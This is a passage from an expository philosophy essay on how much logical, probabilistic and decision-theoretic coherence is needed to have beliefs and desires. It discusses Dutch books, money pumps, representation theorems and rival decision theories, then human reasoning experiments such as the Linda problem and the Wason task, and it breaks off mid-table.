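# How Much Coherence Belief and Desire Require

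## What is the question, and what are the three theories?

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has whenever they take something to be the case (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006), and "desire" for wanting something to be the case. Together, the two explain action. In an example from *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025), Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. This explanation works only if her beliefs and desires fit together to some extent. If she also believed the fridge was empty and wanted to avoid beer, her attitudes would explain her staying put just as well. Philosophers of mind and decision theorists call this fit coherence, and they disagree about how much of it a person, an animal or a machine needs in order to have beliefs and desires at all.

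David Lewis wrote in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he used to think Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east-west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three cannot, because a street within 20 degrees of east-west and a railway within 20 degrees of north-south differ in direction by at least 50 degrees.

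Lewis's own answer was that he believed each of the three claims but not their conjunction. He cannot be credited with everything that follows from the three together, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, and he did not believe every sentence. It seems just as wrong to say that he had no view about the street. His beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments that guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street's direction, another the belief about the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. He never reasoned from both fragments at once. When he finally put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast-southwest, keeping the belief that they were parallel and giving up the other two.

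Being muddled about one street casts no doubt on whether Lewis had beliefs. But suppose he had been this muddled about every street in Princeton, had set off in a new direction each time he wanted to go home, and had alternated between wanting to go home and wanting to stay away, with nothing in his situation to explain the change. At some point, saying "he believes that Nassau Street runs east-west" would no longer help anyone predict what he would say, do or conclude, and it would be doubtful that he had the belief. The question is at what point between the actual Lewis and this imagined one he would stop having beliefs, and why at that point.

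### Belief, desire and three kinds of coherence

In ordinary talk, a person either believes something or does not, but many formal theories use credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Philosophers have long disputed whether full belief is just a high credence or a separate state, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini leave the question open. The counterpart for desire is utility, a number for how strongly someone desires an outcome relative to other outcomes.

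Logical coherence concerns full beliefs. Its weaker form requires only consistency, which means that the beliefs can all be true together. Stricter versions add closure, which means believing whatever follows from what one believes. Lewis's three beliefs were inconsistent, and they were not closed either, because he did not believe their conjunction. If they had been closed, he would have believed everything, since everything follows from inconsistent beliefs.

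Probabilistic coherence requires credences to obey the axioms of probability. No credence is below 0, a logical truth gets credence 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. In *The Dutch Book Arguments*, Pettigrew gives the simple example of someone who violates these axioms by being more confident that sea levels will rise by over 2 metres in the next century than that they will rise by over 1 metre.

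The standard test for this kind of coherence is whether an agent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. The test treats a credence as a betting price. On the reading Alan Hájek starts from, someone with credence ½ in heads values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an agent with credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. The agent will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true and 51 cents for one that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one bet pays, so the agent spends $1.02 to get $1 back.

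Decision-theoretic coherence requires preferences to obey the axioms of a theory of rational choice. The best known axiom is transitivity, which says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A violates it. The matching test is a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with what it started with and less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson describes an agent with these cyclic preferences who starts with A. The agent should be willing to swap A for C and then C for B, and will pay a little to swap B for A. In one example, a dean offers an academic three contracts that the academic ranks in a circle, and charges $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, the academic has the first contract again and is $60 poorer.

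A person can meet one of these standards while failing another. Simon Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* illustrates this with figures for language models that apply equally well to people. Suppose a voter gives each of two candidates a 0.4 chance of winning an election that they cannot both win. Probabilistic coherence then requires the voter to give a 0.8 chance to one or the other winning. If the voter believes whatever seems more likely than not, the voter believes that the first will lose, that the second will lose, and that one of them will win. These beliefs are inconsistent, even though the voter's credences are probabilistically coherent. Goldstein notes that several philosophers nonetheless defend this way of forming beliefs as rational. A theory on which believers must be coherent therefore has to specify which kind of coherence it requires.

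### Truth, evidence and stability

Coherence is easy to confuse with other good qualities in a mind. It is weaker than truth, since a person could consistently believe that Nassau Street and the railway both run due north and be wrong about both. But a set of truths is always consistent, so an inconsistency guarantees at least one error, though it doesn't show where the error lies.

Whether beliefs must respond to evidence is a separate question, and the answers surveyed here do not settle how far beliefs must fit with one another. Someone with a delusion may defend it against all the evidence their doctors and family show them, and keep the rest of their beliefs in line with it. Whether such a state is a belief is disputed, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini lay out the positions. Some philosophers conclude from delusions that belief does not by its nature respond to evidence. Others class religious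 and political convictions as a different kind of mental state from belief. A third group thinks the capacity to respond is present but masked by something else, such as the protection of one's self-image.

Stability is the hardest of the three to distinguish from coherence. The axioms of probability constrain an agent's credences at a single time. Rules for how credences should change with new evidence, such as Conditionalization, are additional, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them separately. Someone who holds a consistent set of opinions on Monday and an equally consistent set of opposite opinions on Tuesday is unstable but never incoherent. The same is true of a person whose answer depends on how the question is worded.

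However, if a man asserts something on one occasion and denies it on the next, an observer who has only his answers may be unable to tell whether he changed his mind in between or held both opinions throughout and expressed one at a time. Lewis's case was of the second kind. By his account, his beliefs never all showed at once, so anyone watching him on a given afternoon would have found his views about Princeton consistent. How incoherent he counts as depends on whether we assess the views he showed that afternoon or all his beliefs, and this matters most for systems whose answers vary a great deal with the occasion.

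### The three theories

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way best made sense of by attributing them. The two most prominent are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Dennett's interpreter takes the "intentional stance", attributing beliefs and desires to a system and predicting that it will do what is rational given them. If a woman boards up her windows, stocks up on supplies and makes certain phone calls, attributing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming reveals a pattern in these actions that a purely physical description would miss. In a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025), Dennett says that any system whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Davidson imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unfamiliar language and must work out the speaker's meanings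 and beliefs together, from behaviour alone. He holds that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to a person's beliefs. Both methods assume that the subject is broadly rational, so an incoherent subject may leave the interpreter with no beliefs or desires to attribute.

Dispositionalists hold that to believe or desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions. A man can believe that plaid ties are hideous while thinking about his lunch, just as salt is soluble while dry. Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, along with one's other beliefs, were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus defended a similar view. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini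 call such versions narrow, and contrast them with wide versions that also count dispositions to have conscious experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel, the main defender of a wide version, includes dispositions to feel surprise when the belief turns out false and to draw conclusions from it in private. This helps explain how people can hold beliefs they don't show, such as a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. On Schwitzgebel's view, a creature with only some of the usual dispositions is a borderline case of a believer, which suggests that a gradual loss of coherence might bring a gradual loss of belief.

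Representationalists hold that to believe or desire something is to have an internal state with that content and the right causal role. Defenders include Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan, Tyler Burge and Eric Mandelbaum, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of the view. On this view, someone who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites stores a representation of that fact and retrieves it days later while watching a video about molluscs. Fodor took the stored item to be a sentence in an inner language of thought, and nothing obvious stops a mind from storing both a sentence and its negation. Other representationalists think the format is closer to a map, which makes contradiction harder to accommodate. Lewis believed that a street ran east-west, that a railway ran north-south and that the two were parallel.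 No single map can show all three, so he would have needed two.

An imagined case shows how these theories differ. An alien named Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like a normal human being, but nobody knows what is going on inside his head. Interpretationists and dispositionalists are inclined to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever they might find inside. On a wide version, his feelings would matter too. For a representationalist, the answer depends on whether he has the right kind of internal states. Philosophers in all three camps have combined their own theory with functionalism, the view that a mental state's typical causes and effects make it the kind of state it is, so functionalism does not decide between the theories.

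### Status, kind and amount

The functionalist's list of typical causes and effects usually includes one that bears on coherence. If someone believes one thing, believes that it implies a second, and reflects on both, this typically causes belief in the second. Nick Zangwill replaces "typically" with "should". He holds that it is part of the essence of belief that such a person *should* believe the second thing. For the functionalist, someone who never drew such conclusions would lack part of what makes a state a belief, but on Zangwill's account they could still have beliefs while constantly failing to believe what they should.

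A constitutive requirement is a condition that a state must meet to be a belief or desire at all, while a norm is a standard that a belief or desire can fail to meet and still be one. For example, a watch that loses ten minutes a day is a poor watch, but an empty watch case is not a watch. Coherence could be a constitutive requirement, a norm, or both, with some coherence needed to have a belief or desire at all and more needed to meet the norm. There are also intermediate views. Zangwill holds that it is constitutive of belief that a norm applies to it, but not that anyone must live up to the norm. Grace Helton and Carolina Flores hold that belief requires a capacity to update one's beliefs rationally, which a believer might have and often fail to use.

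Dutch books and money pumps support coherence as a norm, rather than as a condition for having beliefs or desires. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, describes Dutch book arguments as support for coherence as an epistemic norm, and Gustafsson presents the money pump as a way to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. Both arguments start with an agent who has credences or preferences and show how that agent can lose money, so they could hardly prove that the agent lacks them. Getting from "incoherent agents are irrational" to "incoherent agents have no beliefs" requires a theory of what belief is. One candidate draws on representation theorems, which prove that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. Not everyone accepts that a mind must be rational. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might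 Think*, argue that a system might think in a purely associative way that is not rational at all.

Even someone who grants that coherence is constitutive of belief and desire still has to say which kind is required and how much. Confusing these questions makes some poor arguments look good. If people have desires even though their preferences are sometimes intransitive, then desiring does not require perfect transitivity. But it does not follow that a creature could have desires with no order among its preferences, or that belief does not require logical consistency, which is a different kind of coherence.

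While arguing that language models may not be coherent enough to have beliefs and desires, Goldstein observes that almost no theorist thinks every incoherence rules them out. The question for theories of full belief such as Stalnaker's, he says, is therefore "what level of coherence is required for possession of a belief/desire psychology". He extends the point to Schwitzgebel and Fodor. On his reading they, like the interpretationists, require a believer to conform "by and large" to folk psychology, the everyday understanding of why people act as they do, and so to reason by and large logically.

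The phrase "by and large" applies to something different in each theory. Interpretationists look for order in behaviour. A dispositionalist like Schwitzgebel looks for it in a wider profile that includes private inference and feeling, and Fodor looks for it in the causal relations among stored representations. A system could therefore have enough order in one of these places and too little in another. For example, its stored representations might lead logically to one another while its behaviour, for some unrelated reason, was disordered.

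## What does full coherence demand?

The strictest answer is that a system has beliefs and desires only if its preferences obey every axiom of decision theory. Few philosophers would put it so bluntly, but the answer is appealing because it specifies what kind of coherence is required and how much, and it comes with a method for working out an agent's credences and utilities. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, the preferences alone fix a set of credences and a set of utilities. On the strict view, having credences and utilities is just having preferences that obey these axioms.

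### The axioms

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is different from having no view. Suppose Ruth has job offers in Leeds and Toronto and cannot rank them. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year from Leeds would make her prefer Leeds. If it doesn't, she has no view about how the two jobs compare, and she violates completeness.

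Transitivity rules out cycles, and it also covers indifference. Anyone who prefers the improved Leeds job to the original, and is indifferent between the original and Toronto, must prefer the improved job to Toronto. This is why £100 should have been enough to make Ruth prefer the Leeds job.

Under Savage's sure-thing principle, if two options with uncertain outcomes have the same outcome in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect which option an agent prefers. The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous test of the principle, in which someone chooses between gambles A and B, and then between C and D. The outcome of each gamble depends on which of 100 numbered tickets the person will draw.

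| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because they don't want to risk a guaranteed million, and D over C, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and the prize is much bigger. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If we cover up that column, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. The sure-thing principle therefore allows choosing A and C, or B and D, but not A and D.

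### From preferences to numbers

To maximise expected utility, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an option by the credence that it will occur, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Ramsey and Savage showed that anyone who obeys their axioms chooses as if doing this. Their lists of axioms differ and include some technical ones, but a small example in Ramsey's style can show how utilities and credences can be derived from choices.

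Mina prefers a bicycle to a pen. She doesn't care how a certain coin lands, and she values getting the bicycle on heads and the pen on tails just as much as the reverse. If she thought one side more likely, she would want the bicycle to go with that side, so her credence in heads must be ½. We can choose a scale on which the pen has utility 0 and the bicycle 1. She is indifferent between a watch and a coin toss for the bicycle or the pen, so the watch has utility ½. She is also indifferent between a radio and a coin toss for the bicycle or the watch, so the radio has utility ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

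With these utilities we can measure her credence in something other than the coin. A ticket will get her the bicycle if Liverpool win on Saturday and the pen if they don't. She has no interest in football for its own sake, and she is indifferent between this ticket and the radio, so the ticket also has utility ¾. Her credence that Liverpool will win is then:

(utility of ticket − utility of pen) ÷ (utility of bicycle − utility of pen) = (¾ − 0) ÷ (1 − 0) = ¾

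Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, calls this the betting formula. The agent's credence is the ticket's position between the worst prize and the best. With a credence of ⅔, Mina would have placed the ticket two thirds of the way from the pen to the bicycle.

The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. We could have given the pen 10 and the bicycle 30, in which case the watch would have 20 and the radio 25. Ratios of utilities depend on where we put the zero, so we can't say that Mina desires the bicycle twice as much as the watch, though the watch is halfway between the pen and the bicycle on either scale. Her credence in a Liverpool win doesn't change, since (25 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) is still ¾.

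As Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the credences are unique only on the assumption, built into the standard theorems, that how much an agent values a prize does not depend on the circumstances in which she gets it. Suppose Mina's next ticket is about whether it will snow, and she enjoys every prize half as much when it snows. Her credence in snow is 0.8. With the pen still at 0, a guaranteed bicycle is worth 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 to her, and a bicycle only if it snows is worth 0.8 × ½ = 0.4. The betting formula gives 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67, which is not her credence. Someone with a credence of ⅔ in snow who enjoys prizes equally whatever the weather would make exactly the same choices among bets on snow, so those choices cannot show that the formula has given the wrong credence for Mina.

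### One broken axiom

Each theorem has the form "if an agent obeys these axioms, then...", and it implies nothing about an agent who breaks one. Suppose Mina's preferences are orderly except that she prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple's utility would have to be higher than itself. On the strict view she therefore has no beliefs about anything, although she still bets on Liverpool as before. A defender could apply the theorem to her preferences with the fruit left out, but would then be accepting that an agent whose preferences are only partly orderly can have beliefs, which is a weaker view.

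Ramsey and Savage never held the strict view. Elliott notes that Ramsey used a Dutch book argument against people with incoherent credences, which would make no sense if there were no such people. Elliott also notes that Savage thought of his axioms as an idealised theory of a rational person. Patrick Maher, who later defended interpreting people through their preferences, held that maximising expected utility relative to a set of credences and utilities is sufficient for having them, but not necessary.

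Even someone without cyclic preferences would fail to satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Savage starts with a set of states, which are ways the world might be, and a set of consequences, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. He counts every possible assignment of consequences to states as an act that the agent must be able to rank. If she cares about the weather on her walk home, one of these acts has her walking home in the rain in states where the sky is clear. It is hard to see how anyone could have a preference about that. Elliott (2021) observes in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that the assumption is much more plausible for an agent who cares about only two or three things. People care about many more. Another of Savage's axioms in effect requires the agent to rank likelihoods over an uncountable set of states, which a dog, for example, probably can't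 do.

The strict view also makes decision theory pointless as advice. If only those who maximise expected utility have beliefs and desires, then everyone with beliefs and desires already does what the theory advises, and none of them could fall victim to a money pump.

Meacham and Weisberg consider two ways of relaxing the view. On the first, people's preferences come close to satisfying the axioms, and their credences and utilities are close to those the theorem gives for some nearby set of preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other, equally abstract theories predict human choices better. What the approximate view gets right, such as that people tend to stake more on what they are more confident of, was common knowledge before anyone proved a theorem. On the second, if a person's preferences satisfied the axioms, the resulting numbers would be that person's credences and utilities.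 Meacham and Weisberg object that nobody knows what people would be like if they changed so drastically, and that the claim gives no information about their current credences. The approximate view seems more promising, but it leaves open how close the match must be.

### Rivals to expected utility

Another way to rescue the strict view is to adopt different axioms. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979) holds that people actually choose by judging outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and overweighting small probabilities. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak argues that a rational agent can also care about how risky an option is overall.

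On Buchak's theory, an option's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function leaves probabilities unchanged, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose instead that the function squares them, and that someone facing Allais's gambles assigns utility 0 to winning nothing, 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million. Gamble A is worth 1. Gamble B is worth 0.99² × 1 for the 99% chance of at least $1 million, plus 0.1² × 1 for the 10% chance of improving on that with $5 million, or 0.9901 in total. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and D is worth 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The agent therefore chooses A and D, which violates the sure-thing principle, but still has definite credences and utilities. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose B over A, because B's expected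 utility is 1.09.

However, Buchak's theory still rules out intransitive preferences. It assigns each option a single number and the agent prefers the option with the higher number, so preferences cannot form a cycle. People sometimes have cyclic preferences, so a version of the strict view based on Buchak's axioms would exclude fewer people than one based on Savage's, but it would still exclude some people for a single cycle.

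These rivals also make it harder to read credences off choices. Suppose a squaring agent like the one above gives Liverpool a ½ chance of winning and, like Mina, values a pen at 0 and a bicycle at 1. A ticket for the bicycle if Liverpool win is worth (½)² = ¼ to this agent, and so is a ticket for the bicycle if they don't. An interpreter using the betting formula would conclude that the agent has a credence of ¼ in each outcome, which violates the axioms of probability because the two should add up to 1. An interpreter using Buchak's theory would conclude that the agent has credences that satisfy the axioms and dislikes risk.

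Elliott is less worried by this than Meacham and Weisberg are. He points out that nearly all the rivals add something to expected utility theory, and that they tend to have the betting formula, or something close to it, as a special case. He concludes that the formula must be roughly right about how credence and preference are connected, even if nobody yet knows the exact relation in people. This seems a good reason to give preference a central place in a theory of credence, but it is no reason to require perfect obedience to any one list of axioms.

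### Is fitting the numbers enough?

The strict view may exclude too many believers. It may also count things that are not believers, or attribute the wrong beliefs to those that are. Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that anyone who fits the standard description also fits a rival one. We can replace credences between 0 and 1 with degrees of belief between 1 and 10 by multiplying each credence by 9 and adding 1. We must then also attribute a different rule for choosing, one that cancels out the change. On this description, Mina believes that the coin will land heads and that it will land tails to degree 5.5 each, but she believes that it will land one way or the other to degree 10 rather than 11. Her degrees of belief no longer obey the axioms of probability, but her choices are the same as before.

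One could plausibly reply that Zynda's example involves the same state of mind on a different scale, but this reply doesn't work for Mina and the snow. A person who is 80% confident of snow and enjoys things less in bad weather is in a different state of mind from one who is 67% confident and doesn't care about the weather.

Meacham and Weisberg conclude that being representable as an expected utility maximiser does not make an agent one. We could represent a cash machine as a tireless bank clerk, but it would still not be a clerk. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes starts out as a maximiser. A blow to the head then gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan will put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her to be in danger, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences have not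 changed, the theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems do not guarantee that the probability function they construct matches the agent's degrees of belief.

An interpretationist is unlikely to accept the Holmes case as described. If Holmes would keep protecting Adler whatever happened, it is unclear in what sense he has Moriarty's desires. Meacham and Weisberg foresee this objection and answer that it relies on a further assumption about how belief and desire are connected to preference. They are right that the theorem does not supply this assumption. It has to come from a theory of what belief and desire are, so the theorem cannot replace such a theory.

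Behaviour also doesn't fully reveal the preferences that the theorems start from. A choice reveals only which option the agent likes best among those she thinks she has. Elliott asks how we could find out her preference between the 83rd and 84th options on her list. The usual proposal is to consider what she would choose if she had only those two. But if she found that nearly everything she could normally do had become impossible, she would have learned something very strange about the world. Her beliefs would probably change considerably, so her choice might not reveal the preference she has now.

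Elliott also works through a numerical case based on an argument of Lewis's. Suppose an act could turn out in three ways. On one interpretation, the agent's credences in the three outcomes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the utilities are 3, 6 and 9. On another, the credences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and the utilities are 7, 7 and 5. In both cases the credences add up to 0.6 and the act's average utility, weighted by credence, is 7, so the two interpretations yield the same prediction about whether the agent will perform the act. But on the first, the agent thinks the third outcome is the most likely and the best, while on the second the agent rules it out. Lewis's remedy was to favour the interpretation on which the agent's attitudes are more reasonable, which is a constraint from outside the axioms.

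### The monk

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) imagine a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He is confident that the mountain in front of him is Everest and not K2, but he won't bet on it because he is indifferent among all things. This indifference makes his preferences complete and transitive, and they also satisfy the sure-thing principle. The only axiom he violates is a technical one that requires the agent to prefer something to something else. Without that axiom, his preferences would be compatible with any credences.

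Elliott is inclined to think such a monk is possible, though some people doubt it because they think anyone would rather not be kicked in the shins. Elliott also shows that the argument doesn't depend on the monk. In most decision theories, the axioms that guarantee at least one fitting set of credences are weaker than those that guarantee only one. So some agents who do want things will still have preferences that fit more than one set of credences.

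Elliott concludes that a person's credences are more than their preferences at the time, but he defends a looser connection between the two, which he finds in Ramsey. For Ramsey, the degree of a belief is a causal property, roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. The monk's confidence that he is looking at Everest could then be a state that would lead him to bet heavily on Everest if he came to want money. Two monks with different credences would differ in what they would do if they had desires, even though neither has any preferences now. A dispositionalist could accept this, and so could a representationalist who thinks that a state's causal role helps to make it a belief.

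### Redescribing the outcomes

Mina's fruit cycle comes from *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page by the research group AI Impacts. The cycle disappears if we describe her options in more detail. When she takes an apple rather than a pear, we can call the outcome "an apple when she refused a pear". When she turns down an apple for a quince, the apple would have been "an apple when she refused a quince". If these are different outcomes, her three choices involve six outcomes rather than three, and none occurs in more than one choice. We can then give utility 1 to each outcome she chooses and 0 to each she turns down, so that she maximises utility every time. The money pump also disappears, because the apple she ends up with is no longer the same outcome as the apple she started with.

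AI Impacts, crediting Rohin Shah, points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above every other. A man who twitches on the ground all day is coherent if what he wants most is to make precisely those twitches in that order. If we may describe outcomes however we like, the strict view is no longer very demanding, because it rules out no behaviour.

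Less extreme redescriptions are common. Meacham and Weisberg note that many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. Perhaps they enjoy getting a fifth off the price, in which case they may be maximising utility after all. Meacham and Weisberg object that if we count every bias and impulse as part of utility, utility becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". We could then never explain a choice by saying that something interfered with the person's pursuit of what they wanted.

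In *Natural Reasons* (1989), Susan Hurley argued that requirements of consistency have no force unless there are limits on what people can intelligibly want. John Broome proposed a specific limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Under his proposal, we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Mina has no reason to care which other fruit she turned down, so getting an apple is the same outcome whichever fruit she rejected, and her preferences are cyclic after all.

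In Broome's own, harder example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly when he could be in the mountains. He might say that staying at home after refusing to go mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing to go to Rome, since only the first is cowardly. On Broome's test, Maurice's coherence depends on whether it is rational to care about this difference, and we can't determine that from the axioms of decision theory. James Dreier, in a 1996 paper on rational preference, hoped to keep decision theory within a Humean view, on which reason places no limits on what people want for its own sake. Broome's test is awkward for that view because it makes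 coherence depend on which preferences are reasonable.

Redescription creates a problem for Maurice as well. Completeness requires him to have a preference between staying at home having refused the mountains and staying at home having refused Rome. Nobody could offer him a direct choice between these, because what he has refused depends on what he was offered. At best we could ask which of the two choices he would rather face, but someone determined to redescribe the outcomes could then distinguish them by that choice too.

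Broome designed his test for a theory of rational preference, and it is probably too strict for a theory of what it takes to have desires. A man might like apples best and quinces least, but hate eating an apple if he has refused a quince to get it, for no reason he can give. He would avoid buying apples in shops that also sell quinces, ask friends to hide their quinces before offering him an apple, and choose between fruits exactly as Mina does. Broome's test would classify his preferences as cyclic, even though his strange desire explains much of what he does. A better test is whether the extra detail in the description helps to explain anything besides the choices that prompted it. If Mina shows no sign of caring about refused fruit outside her three choices, the redescription explains nothing about her. The utility function that ranks an agent's actual history highest also fails this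 test, because we can write it down only when the history is over, and we could have constructed one to fit any other history equally well.

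## How coherent are people and other animals?

Ordinary people have beliefs and desires, so a coherence requirement that most of them fail is too strict. Which requirements this rules out depends on how incoherent people are. Psychologists and economists have been testing people's coherence since the 1950s, and they have found that some people violate the axioms of probability, miss simple logical consequences or have circular preferences. They disagree about how many of these violations are genuine.

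### Linda

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an imaginary woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students had to say which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

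The students may have read "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of ruling this out. When 119 other students rated the probability of each statement on a scale from 1 to 9, 82% gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. When the shorter statement ended with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of 75 students still judged the feminist bank teller more probable. Another 60 students chose which of the two they would bet on to win $10, and 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable on the scale.

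Doctors did no better on medical questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank by probability the symptoms a patient might have, for example after a blood clot in the lung. Shortness of breath is typical after such a clot, and partial paralysis is very rare. Across five problems of this kind, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the typical and the rare symptom together as more probable than the rare symptom alone.

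These answers are incoherent but far from random. In a version with eight statements about Linda, the statements' average rankings for probability closely matched their rankings for how well Linda fitted the stereotype, with a correlation of 0.98. Someone who knew the students were judging by resemblance could have predicted their answers much better than someone who assumed they were obeying the axioms of probability.

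The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to how such questions are worded, and argues that many biases disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead. Collins recounts the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. When people are asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer of them give a larger number for the feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman had noticed this effect themselves, and thought that asking about numbers of people makes it easier to see that one group contains the other. Gigerenzer attributes the original result to the word "probable", which can also mean "plausible", and it is not incoherent to find the fuller story about Linda more plausible.

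If he is right, many of the 85% did not report their credences. But his explanation fits the betting version less well, because that question does not contain the word "probable". The mistake also doesn't seem to come from misreading "and". In 1980, 72% of 93 people thought that if Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final, he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Tversky and Kahneman then showed another 56 people sequences of won and lost sets, and asked which of these outcomes each sequence fitted. Almost all answered correctly, and counted matches that Borg lost after losing the first set as fitting "lose the first set".

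### Four cards

Peter Wason's selection task, which he introduced in 1966, tests whether people can see what would make a claim false. Participants see four cards showing A, D, 4 and 7, and are told that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must pick the cards they need to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would make the claim false. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4, and typically only about one in ten gives the right answer.

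People do much better with some other versions. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students to imagine they were police officers enforcing a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards stood for a beer drinker, a Coke drinker, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. Nearly three quarters correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the problem has much the same logical structure as the one about vowels.

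The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that such experiments reveal errors of performance rather than a lack of competence. Linguists make this distinction about grammar. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence and gets the verb wrong still knows the grammar. Cohen thought ordinary people are likewise competent reasoners who can make mistakes when they are inattentive or a question is misleading. He even held that no experiment could show that they are incompetent, because standards of good reasoning ultimately come from their own intuitions.

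Some evidence suggests that people who make these mistakes understand the rule and have only slipped. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted 24 doctors with their mistakes, none defended their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. Someone who recognises a mistake when it is pointed out must have some grasp of the rule. However, Tversky and Kahneman also showed 58 students two arguments about whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The first was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the second was that Linda closely resembles a feminist. 65% of the students found the second argument more convincing. They preferred the wrong argument even with the right one in front of them, which is hard to explain as a slip.

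Cohen's position also risks becoming untestable. If every error counts as a failure of performance, crediting people with competence doesn't help us predict how they will reason. The distinction between competence and performance is useful only if we can say in advance what would remove an error, such as more time or a clearer question. It still matters for theories of belief, because a theory that requires only a capacity for coherent reasoning is compatible with many more mistakes than one that requires the reasoning itself to be coherent.

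### Preferences that run in circles

The mathematician Kenneth May carried out one of the first experiments on transitivity, which Moscati (2004) describes in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*. May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, whom he ranked as follows:

| Partner | Intelligence | Beauty | Wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
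| Y | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Z | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

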